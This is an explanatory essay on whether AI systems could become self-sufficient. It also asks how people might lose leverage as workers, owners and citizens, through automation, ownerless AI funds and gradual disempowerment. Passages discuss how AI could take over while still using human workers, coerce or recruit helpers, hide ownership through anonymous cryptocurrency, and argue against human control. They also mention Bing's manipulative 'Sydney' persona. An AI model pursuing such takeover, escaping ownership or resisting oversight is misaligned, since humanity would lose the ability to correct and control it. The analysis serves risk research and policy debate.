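Self-sufficient machines could maintain, power and reproduce themselves with no human work. Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test for this in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems pass if they, together with their chips, robots and factories, "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every person suddenly died.

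Passing the test would take more than copying a program, which takes seconds, because the copies need hardware to run on. Cotra grants that AI systems could begin by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the chips they already had. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips, buildings and power stations, as well as replacements for whatever broke.

Passing the test also depends on what people have installed. An AI system that knows how to run a power station fails if the site has no robots and people still do the repairs. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what is installed would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because closing it would let companies produce AI faster and more cheaply.

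### From quartz to data centre

Globaia's *AI Backbone · 2026* maps the supply chain from mines to data centres. A simplified version follows quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as it becomes silicon ingots and then wafers. A lithography machine prints circuits on the wafers with light, which it makes by vaporising droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only one company, ASML, builds these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to *The Silicon Leash* by the blogger dnhkng. A plant that can use them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The finished chip goes to a data centre, where it needs a steady supply of electricity.

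Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in 2026, discuss where people still come in. Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who writes about AI and has followed driverless cars for years. AI Impacts, a research project, covers some of the same ground. People still have a part in every stage:

| Stage | Examples of work that people still do |
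|---|---|
| Mining | Support driverless trucks where a mine has them, and operate other machines |
| Ingots and wafers | Run and repair the plant |
| Chips | Repair machines and find the settings that stop a particular fault |
| Data centre | Construct the building and connect cables in cramped spaces |
| Electricity | Run power stations and replace broken parts |

Cotra would like someone to count these jobs stage by stage. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

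How soon the machines would stop if people stopped work depends on which jobs those people do. AI Impacts gives the life of an AI chip as five to seven years. Suppose chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread. If production stopped, a sixth of the original stock would wear out each year, so half would still be working after three years. A walkout at the power stations could stop most machines much sooner, although a data centre with its own solar panels might keep running.

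### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly taken longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Waymo's cars now work, but the company needs years to build more and get permission to run them.

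He also thinks robots' bodies are far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, while a robot may go back to the factory because one motor in its elbow has worn out.

The number of people the machines need depends heavily on how much repair they require. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and a technician takes four hours to fix it. A technician who works 40 hours a week can look after ten robots, so a million robots need 100,000 technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, fewer than 2,000 technicians could do the job. Robots that could repair one another would need no technicians, but they would have to be very dexterous.

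Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does, and she thinks the same was true of driverless cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be to replace what workers know. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers know was never written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on that knowledge, since chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first.

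*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible industrial base that extracts materials, assembles robots and builds new factories and power plants, doubling many times without running short of human labour. AI systems could speed up its start by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

Cotra sees another route that needs no humanoid robots, in which highly intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades. Neither has much evidence about this route, whereas anyone can check the progress of humanoid robots.

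### Robots at work in factories and mines

The research firm IDC estimates that makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Counts that include only industrial and professional buyers are much lower. About 70 per cent of the shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. About 30 per cent went into real work, up from about 16 per cent in 2025.

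IDC expects robot shipments to pass 750,000 a year by 2030. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026 and double that every year, they will ship 800,000 in 2030 and will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. Lee thinks replacing human workers would take between 100 million and a billion robots, so Cotra's ten years is not absurd on numbers alone. But this calculation assumes that shipments double ten times and that robots never wear out. If each robot lasted only a year, about 50 million would be working at the end of 2036.

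The robots also have to be able to do the jobs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory handled over 60,000 parts in a year. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. One skilled worker could therefore load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

After about 15,000 practice grasps, the factory's robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. But at 90 attempts an hour, a 2 per cent failure rate means almost two failures an hour. If somebody has to sort out each one, the factory has automated most of the job but still needs a person nearby. Lee expects this to be common, with companies buying cheap specialised robots that do 95 to 99 per cent of a task and hiring people for the rest.

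Other factories report similar limits. In *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, Jacobs reports that UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, admits its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and that a person has to change the robot's hands between tasks. BMW used humanoids for 11 months to load more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Sellers notes that each deployment he describes covers one task in one controlled area, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that picking up a single piece of fabric is still difficult because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

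Mines have gone further, with specialised machines. Komatsu put its first commercial driverless haulage system to work in 2008 and its 1,000th very large driverless truck in 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Growth started slowly, but it can speed up once a system works. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks now run without drivers. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* reports that they took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the most recent 100 million.

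Driverless mines still employ people. EACON, a supplier that says it has automated more than 2,500 trucks, describes building "a strong local support team" in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (2026) reports that Australian mines are retraining workers for changed jobs. Cost, regulation and a shortage of skills were still slowing adoption in December 2026, according to Singh's *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026). Construction and repair work outside such sites may be harder to automate. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace cables, a job that differs from one pole to the next.

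The evidence so far favours Lee on how much work people still do, and gives Cotra some support on how fast machines can spread once they work. Ten years therefore looks early for full self-sufficiency. But all these robots run on current software, and much better software could make the 2026 record a poor guide.

### How few people, and how expert?

People could lose most of this leverage long before machines can do without them entirely. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three milestones on the way to that point. Suppose people and machines together make 1,000 bottles a day, and people alone could make 50.

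- Adequacy: the machines alone can make at least a few bottles.
- Parity: the machines alone make more than 50, so removing them would cost more output than removing the people.
- Supremacy: the machines alone make more than 1,000, because people only get in the way.

Cotra says that no major sector has reached adequacy, because output would fall to zero in all of them without people. She thinks AI research is very close to it and expects chip and power production to follow. Even at parity, production could still depend heavily on people. If people and machines together made 1,000 bottles and the machines alone could make 60, a walkout by the people would cut output by 94 per cent.

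Cotra also asks how many people the machines would need and how much those people would have to know. In one scenario, an AI system directs unskilled workers through earpieces and watches through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee expects it to take far more, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

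How hard it is to organise a strike depends on how many people the machines need and how many could do the work. If the machines need *k* people and *N* are able and available, a strike succeeds only if more than *N* − *k* of them refuse, which is a share greater than 1 − *k*/*N*.

| People able to do the work | People needed | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million specialists | 10 million | More than 17% |
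| 12 million specialists | 1 million | More than 92% |
| 12 million specialists | 1,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 4 billion people with earpieces | 10 million | More than 99.7% |

In the last row, the machines need as many workers as in the first, but a strike is almost hopeless because nearly anyone can replace a striker. So people can lose this leverage as machines gain expert knowledge, even if no robot takes anybody's job. Cotra has a related worry that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, they might find enough by coercing a few and recruiting others who are willing to help.

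### A machine economy that needs no customers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe what could happen if machines no longer needed people. In their scenario, which resembles the production web that Critch described a year later, companies that run themselves spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and forestry. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose "its trade leverage for influencing their activities".

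People have leverage over an automated economy as customers as well as workers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and industries increasingly serve robots. A boycott by people would then cost those industries little.

Critch and Krueger argue that such an economy could be "prepotent", meaning that it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that people could not stop the change even if they all agreed to. They add that people can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and oxygen levels, while engineers can design machines for the seabed or for Mars. A machine economy's waste or use of resources would therefore endanger people unless the leading companies coordinated to protect them for some reason other than the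 value of human work. Since nobody in particular would have launched this economy, perhaps nobody would have arranged those protections.

Critch and Krueger credit the argument to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". But in the passage they quote, Turing expected this because thinking machines would outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not mention trade there, so the economic argument is more Critch and Krueger's own than they claim.

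The claim that machines become prepotent once people lose trade leverage over them also needs more support. A self-sufficient group of machines on one island would need nothing from people, but a government might still be able to cut its cables or destroy its power station. Self-sufficiency makes machines unstoppable only if people have also lost their other means of stopping them. Those means could fail if the machines were spread across many countries, or if people depended on them for food.

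### Needed but not in control

Machines could also escape people's control while they still needed people. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while relying on people for important physical tasks. Similarly, plantation owners relied on enslaved workers for nearly everything, but those workers did not control the plantations.

Workers can use their leverage only if they know what their work supports. A technician who replaces a cooling pump in a data centre may not know which models run there or what they are doing. An AI system wouldn't need to persuade her to help, because she is already paid to do the job. AI Impacts argues that an AI system would struggle to enslave or persuade all the skilled people it needed, since they are spread around the world. That argument is good if the system openly demands their help, but weaker if it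 leaves their jobs and pay unchanged.

The workers also have to stop together and be able to bear the consequences. If one technician refuses, another will probably replace her. If all the power workers refuse, hospitals and water pumps lose electricity along with the data centres, so the strikers face the same problem as someone deciding whether to switch off a system that everyone depends on. Workers could do less damage by refusing only to install new AI chips, but the existing chips would run for years.

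The need for human work gives the strongest protection against an AI system that might otherwise kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that a system that did so today would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to maintain the grid and make chips. A cautious system would first have to test whether it could do those jobs, and people would notice it learning to run mines and chip plants more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. The argument assumes that the system has long-term goals and must survive to achieve them. One reader objected that the AI Impacts post overlooks obvious ways round some of the obstacles.

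Machines' dependence on human workers protects, at most, the people whose work is needed. If 10,000 technicians could keep the machines running, that dependence would give no one a reason to look after the other eight billion people. Those people would need some other claim on what the machines produced, such as owning the machines.

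## Does owning the machines keep people in control?

The owner of a bottle factory doesn't have to work there to decide what it makes. The same might hold for a whole economy. If machines did all the work and people owned all the machines, people would also own the output, and could sell it, give it away or order the machines to make something else. On this view, people could lose all their leverage as workers and still be in charge.

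The owner of a bottle factory can visit it, read its accounts and dismiss its manager, but someone with a few shares in a thousand companies can do little of this, and many people own no shares at all. The view that ownership keeps people in control also assumes that every machine will continue to have a human owner.

### What happens to wages

The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which is everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a chip plant. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's historical share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent. That leaves a labour share of between 60 and 80 per cent, even though machines have multiplied.

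Trammell's explanation is that tools need people to use them. A third hammer is of little use to a carpenter who already has two, so as owners accumulate tools, each tool earns less and each hour of work becomes more valuable. He compares the owners to people who hold all the wells in a desert. Suppose 100 wells each earn $10 a day, for a total of $1,000. If the owners dig another 100 and the price of water falls until each well earns $4, their total drops to $800, and the people who drink the water gain.

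A robot that could do any job wouldn't need a human to work alongside it, so owners could keep adding robots without making them much less useful. Trammell expects capital's share of income to approach 100 per cent in that case. But if some important goods still needed human work, labour's share could even rise, because people would spend more and more of their money on those goods.

The economists Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, give a model that shows how much depends on such assumptions. It has physical capital *K*, human labour *L* and artificial labour Λ, which is the work that AI systems and robots do in place of people. Machines perform a share β of all tasks. Human labour contributes *H* = (1 − β) × *a*^θ × *L*^ρ, and artificial labour contributes *A* = β × Λ^ρ. Here *a*^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks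 they still do, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily artificial labour replaces human labour. If physical capital earns a share α of national income, then

labour share = (1 − α) × *H*/(*H* + *A*).

Suppose α is 0.4, machines do half the tasks, AI gives people no extra help, and there is one unit of each kind of labour. The labour share is then 30 per cent. Now suppose artificial labour grows 100-fold and nothing else changes.

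| How easily artificial labour replaces people | New labour share | Change in total wages |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (ρ = 0.5) | 5.5% | Up 41% |
| Very easily (ρ = 0.8) | 1.5% | Down 53% |

Wages rise when ρ is less than 1 − α (here, 0.6). Workers can therefore become richer or poorer as the labour share collapses. The model leaves out Trammell's case of a rising labour share, because that would require ρ below zero.

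As machines come close to doing every task, total wages depend on whether the value of the tasks left to people rises as fast as their number falls. If machines take over nine-tenths of the tasks that people still do, the remaining tasks have to become ten times as valuable to keep total wages where they were. Even if they don't, the remaining workers might do well. Suppose every job consists of five core tasks and needs a person unless machines can do all five. When machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, about 4.9 per cent of jobs still need someone. At 99.9 per cent, only 0.5 per cent do. Total wages could fall by nine-tenths between those two points while pay in each remaining job stayed the same.

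Edhan and Hellman also describe a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which growing computing power lets machines do more of the valuable work and the share of income paid to workers approaches zero. In an economy like that, nearly everyone would depend on what they owned, or on what owners or governments gave them.

### When automation pays for itself

Building machines takes savings, some of which come from wages, for example through pension contributions. If automation cut wages quickly, it could lose part of its own funding. Edhan and Hellman say an economy reaches "automation breakaway" when saving out of the income from physical capital and artificial labour covers the full cost of maintaining the machines and continuing to automate. At that point, automation no longer needs savings from wages.

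Breakaway requires *B* = Σ − *T* to be zero or more. Σ is the saving from the two kinds of machine income, and *T* is the smallest investment that keeps the existing stock in repair and extends automation at the required pace.

Suppose a country's national income is $100 billion. Owners of physical capital receive $40 billion, owners of artificial labour receive $10 billion, and workers receive $50 billion. If the owners save 30 per cent of their income, their savings, Σ, are $15 billion. If *T* is $18 billion, the other $3 billion must come from workers' savings. Some years later, owners of artificial labour receive $30 billion and workers receive $30 billion. Σ is now $21 billion, so even if *T* has risen to $20 billion, automation can continue without workers' savings.

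National income hasn't grown in this example, and with the same split, the condition would still hold if income had fallen to $96 billion. One of the paper's more surprising results is that automation can bring breakaway closer while making the economy less productive, because it moves income from workers to the owners of machines. Breakaway can also come long before full automation, since people in the example still earn 30 per cent of national income by working. It can be temporary too, because the country needs workers' money again if the next round of automation adds more to the cost than to the owners' savings.

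Breakaway can happen whether many people own the machines or only a few do. The model sorts savings by the kind of income they come from, and a nurse whose pension fund holds shares in a robot company receives machine income too. The $21 billion could come from ten million households with equal holdings or from one family. But breakaway does remove a possible source of leverage, because workers could no longer slow automation by refusing to lend to it. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

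### How few the owners may be

About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell, and in 2022 about 42 per cent held no shares. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and what appears to be well over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

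If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, since income would then follow wealth. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or electricity. The assets most likely to gain are shares, especially in young private companies that small investors can't buy into. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell suggests that the coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

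Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that inequality might stop growing, because everyone will have equally good AI advisers and so earn about the same return on their investments. Each person's share of total wealth would then stay roughly fixed. Trammell replies that equal returns are not enough, because some people save more than others. Over a long enough time, the most persistent savers and their heirs would end up with nearly everything. In the past, their saving would have raised wages and lowered returns, but this would stop happening once machines can run without workers. His forecast depends on people's future saving habits and on governments not taxing wealth heavily, and nobody can know either.

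People without capital need not be poor. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that governments could pay everyone an income out of the wealth that AI creates. It calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1 per cent of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. But people who live on such a gift have no say in what the machines make next, and the donor can stop giving. If a few thousand families owned the machines, human control would mean control by those families alone. The disconnection argument requires that whoever can disconnect the machines act for people at large, and ownership alone doesn't give anyone a reason to do that.

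### Owners who don't manage

Even people who own the machines may not direct them. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity's position with that of the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats were at best a minor force. They had started out running the government and owning nearly all the capital, which should have kept them dominant, since the new factories and railways needed huge investments.

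Beren gives several reasons why landowning aristocrats lost ground to industrialists. Factories replaced land as the main form of capital. Aristocrats would have struggled to buy a share of everything, since most of the growth came from new firms that weren't yet for sale. Many industrialists also started with one small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they never needed the aristocrats' money again.

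Beren adds that owners can't capture all the value of something they rent out unless they know what it is worth to each customer. Suppose a company rents computing time to AI agents at $10 an hour. One agent uses an hour to earn $11 and another to earn $30. The company can't tell them apart, so it charges both the same and the second agent keeps $20. If agents can save and invest such gains, they will build up capital of their own. Beren calculates that even a 1 per cent leak in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners to almost nothing. At that rate, their share would halve in 69 rounds. He thinks the leak in real economies is far larger.

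One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were also people, so the human share of all wealth stayed at 100 per cent. Similarly, an agent's $20 goes to whoever owns the agent. The human share falls only if machines can keep what they earn, which depends on whether machines can exist without owners.

Beren's argument about management doesn't need that assumption. He holds that investors have little control over the companies they own because managers know and care far more about each company. Suppose an investor has $100,000 spread evenly over 1,000 companies, or $100 in each. Spending an hour on one company's accounts takes $20 worth of her time, but even if that hour somehow raised the company's value by 10 per cent, she would gain only $10. She is right not to read the accounts, and if all the other shareholders are in the same position, nobody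 reads them.

A shareholder can have formal control over her share of a company but almost no effective control. Beren expects the gap between the two to widen when AI systems run companies, since they will work faster and in industries that investors don't understand. He thinks people could permanently lose control while they still owned almost everything on paper.

He concedes that shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses by managers. Rewards tied to results can do more, at least where owners can recognise a good result. Large shareholders also have more reason to pay attention, since someone with $100 million in the company would gain $10 million from the same hour of reading. So the more widely people spread the ownership of machines, the less reason each owner has to supervise them.

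### Property with no human owner

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Frank Fagan (2026) considers how a machine might come to have no owner. His example is a program that collects news stories, e-mails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays for its own servers. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the program would still send out the newsletter every morning.

Fagan, a law professor, describes three ways a program could end up with no identifiable owner. An owner might lose track of it, as people lose pets without tags. A program might create another program with no record of where it came from. Or somebody might make a program untraceable to avoid taxes or liability for the harm it does.

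Taxes could help ownerless programs spread. Suppose two programs each charge $50 to file a tax return, and each return costs them $40. The program with a known owner pays 25 per cent tax on its profit and has $7.50 left to invest, while the untraceable one pays no tax and has the full $10. The untraceable program can expand faster or cut its price, and customers may not care who owns it.

An ownerless firm might also save by paying no dividends. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, writes the earnings that firms keep for growth as

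retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes.

If competition favours the firms that grow fastest, it favours those that minimise each deduction. The ecologist Pueyo concludes that firms paying profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owner or are owned only by other firms. Critch's production web, the self-contained group of automated companies, would have this advantage.

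Pueyo presents the idea that ownerless firms would outgrow owned ones as a thought experiment about an economy with extremely advanced technology and few political restraints. The argument overlooks the money that owners contribute. A young firm may need outside funding, and investors will provide it only if they expect a return. Owners who want growth can also leave all the profits in the firm, which then grows as fast as an ownerless one. An ownerless firm therefore has an advantage only over firms whose owners take profits out to spend.

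An ownerless company is probably illegal today. American corporations must have human directors, and Fagan reads the law as requiring humans at the top of every chain of ownership. The most likely gap is the limited liability company, whose owners are called members. Its only member could sign an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Under a model law that American states can adopt, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Fagan notes that the agreement may be able to change this rule. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a company could lawfully last.

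But a program could keep running without being a lawful company if it held cryptocurrency at an anonymous address and rented servers from anyone who accepted it as payment.

### How an ownerless fund could draw level

Suppose people hold 95 per cent of all wealth and an ownerless machine fund holds 5 per cent. Both earn 8 per cent a year. The fund reinvests everything, while people spend 3 percentage points of their return on food, houses and holidays. People's wealth therefore grows by 5 per cent a year and the fund's by 8 per cent.

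People start with 19 times as much as the fund, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each year. The two hold equal amounts after *t* years, where (1.08/1.05)^*t* = 19, so *t* = ln 19 ÷ ln(1.08/1.05), or about 105 years. After roughly another 105 years, the fund would hold 95 per cent.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return for both | 8% | 30% |
| Part of the return that people spend | 3 points | 10 points |
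| Time until the fund draws level | About 105 years | About 37 years |
| People's wealth by then, compared with the start | Over 160 times | Over 800 times |

Nobody gets poorer in either case. People become extremely rich but still lose their majority. Beren similarly thinks people may live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Because they are getting richer, people might not notice the loss or mind it.

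How much people spend matters more here than how fast the economy grows. If both sides earned 30 per cent but people spent only 3 points, the fund would need about 126 years to draw level. A small difference in returns also matters. If the fund earned 8 per cent, and people earned 7 per cent and still spent 3 points, the fund would draw level in about 78 years.

A family that saved everything it earned would catch up with everyone else at the same rate as the fund, which is why Trammell expects the most persistent savers to win. But a family's heirs may spend the money or quarrel over it, and a government can tax it. The calculation assumes that the fund has none of these problems, never has its property seized, and can find good investments for a century. It shows how a small fund could outgrow everyone else if left alone, but doesn't address whether people would leave it alone for that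 long.

### What could keep ownership in human hands

Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with most ownerless machines. Under the doctrine of accession, whoever owns a cow also owns her calf. Likewise, the owner of a program could own any program it creates, if someone can trace the connection. If nobody can, he would let the first person to take control of the program keep it, as hunters keep wild animals they catch. If gaining access to an encrypted program costs $5 million and the program is worth $2 million, nobody will bother, so a government could offer a bounty of a little over $3 million. He sees no advantage in declaring that such programs belong to the state, because the state wouldn't control them until someone had captured them.

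This works only if people can find the program and capture it faster than it makes hidden copies. Even then, it restores only formal control, because the hunter who catches a trading program becomes its owner but may understand it no better than the woman with 1,000 shareholdings understands her companies.

Banning machines from owning property would be simpler in principle. The law could require an identified person behind every company, bank account and large digital wallet. Beren would go further and prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves. He argues that businesses have little direct reason to build such independent agents, since agents that follow instructions are more useful to them. That should make a ban easier to obey, although he warns that competition may push firms to gradually give agents more autonomy.

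A ban would work only if nearly every country with good banks and data centres enforced it, because a fund needs only one safe place to keep its money. Officials would also have to check that the people named on the forms actually make the decisions, because a man paid $500 a month to sign whatever a program sends him would satisfy the rule on paper.

Not everyone wants such a ban. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. A fund run by such agents could then hold property openly. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power is much less troubling if AI systems deserve a say in the future, as children do. This reader accepts that ownership might not keep people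 in control, and questions whether they should stay in control.

Voting shares could give human owners some control as well as an income. Owners could elect the directors of a machine-run company, set limits on what it does and replace the system that manages it. For this to work, they have to understand the decisions they vote on, and someone has to carry out the result even if the managing system advises against it. If many people each own a small share, they would need a representative with enough at stake to read the accounts.

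Companies that own each other could also make human votes useless. Suppose company A owns 60 per cent of company B, and B owns 60 per cent of A. People own the other 40 per cent of each, but they can never outvote the software that runs both companies unless the law stops companies from voting such shares.

A public fund would hold shares on behalf of everyone, including people who own nothing now. Suppose national income is $100,000 a head and the labour share is 60 per cent, so wages average $60,000 a head. Automation then triples income to $300,000 a head and cuts the labour share to 10 per cent, so wages fall to $30,000. The other $270,000 a head goes to the owners of capital. If the fund owned one-ninth of the capital, it would earn enough to replace the lost $30,000.

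But a fund that pays out everything it earns doesn't grow, and its share of capital would shrink as other owners reinvested. If capital earns 8 per cent a year and the other owners' wealth grows by 5 per cent, the fund can pay out only 3 percentage points of its return without losing share. To pay $30,000 per person while keeping its share, it would have to own about 30 per cent of the capital. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to acquire that stake through purchases or taxes when shares were likely to be expensive and their owners powerful.

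Taxes on capital can slow the owners whose wealth grows fastest. Trammell thinks a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been. In the slow-growth example, a yearly tax of 3 per cent on the machine fund's wealth would keep its share at 5 per cent if the government spent the proceeds. In the fast-growth example, the tax would have to be 10 per cent. The tax has to be global because capital can move between countries, and governments can tax only the wealth they can find.

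If a public fund owns the machines, whoever votes its shares controls a large part of the economy. Citizens would own the machines much as they own an army, directing them only through a government, and only if they could dismiss that government.

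## Will institutions still serve people whose work they do not need?

Voters can dismiss a government only if its officials, soldiers and police accept the result. Today those are all people with relatives and neighbours among the voters, and they are paid largely from taxes on other people's work. If machines did the policing and their profits supplied the taxes, a government might find it much easier to ignore an election. The disconnection argument assumes that whoever holds the switch acts for the public, but they may do so only while they need the public.

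### Six claims about institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this worry in detail. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not that is just. They then make six claims about economies, cultures and states:

1. These systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
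2. People keep them aligned deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If machines replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, machines may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to obtain laws that make them wealthier.
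6. If the systems drift far enough together, people end up disempowered, which means that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Most of the argument depends on the influence that people have without trying. A glassworks that poisons the local river will have trouble hiring in the town, even if nobody organises a boycott, because workers want clean water. If machines tend the furnaces, the company can ignore the town unless a law stops it. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of influence because they have never seen an economy without it.

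American consumers account for about 70 per cent of national spending. Most of them earn the money they spend by working, and firms compete to supply them. Income from owning machines could replace wages, but only for people who own enough machines.

People may also lose influence before machines can do their jobs. Suppose a school leaver expects machines to take over furnace maintenance within ten years. She won't spend four years learning it, and no company will pay for her apprenticeship. The resulting shortage of technicians gives companies another reason to automate.

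Culture, which here includes beliefs and customs as well as art, has depended on people to pass it on. A belief that leads its followers to starve tends to disappear with them, which has limited how much harm any belief could do. Machines that write, recommend and repeat ideas might keep spreading such a belief after it had ruined everyone who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mild example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and developers trained later models on data that included these texts. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only part of the process.

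A state needs taxes, staff and soldiers, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without being forced. If a government mistreats the families of its own police, the police may stand aside during the next uprising. Automated police would have no families, so the government would not face this risk. If machines also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another machine to understand the rules.

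### Losing influence when nobody takes it

*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how people could lose control even if the machines follow instructions and don't seek power. Each decision to rely on the machines makes sense at the time. A politician wins an election with the help of an AI adviser, and her rivals start using similar ones. A company's board overrules its software, and the share price falls because the software's strategy was better. Officials find that they don't understand the system running a public service well enough to change it.

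Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, while machines make most decisions and command most resources | People cannot afford land, energy or food in a growing economy |
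| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that machines mostly produce | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue, while officials rely on machines to write and apply the law | The state shuts people out of decisions and treats them as a risk to manage |

They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

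Absolute disempowerment can happen even while incomes rise. Suppose a household earns $40,000 a year and spends $15,000 on housing, food and energy. Its income doubles to $80,000, but companies that need land and electricity for their machines bid up prices until the same necessities cost $90,000. Even if entertainment were almost free by then, the household couldn't afford what it needs to live.

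Some people would not mind relative disempowerment. 80,000 Hours grants that a world where benevolent machines looked after everyone could resemble a utopia. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people there would live well without being in control, since they could not choose different goals if they changed their minds. They also could do nothing if the machines' idea of a good life began to differ from theirs.

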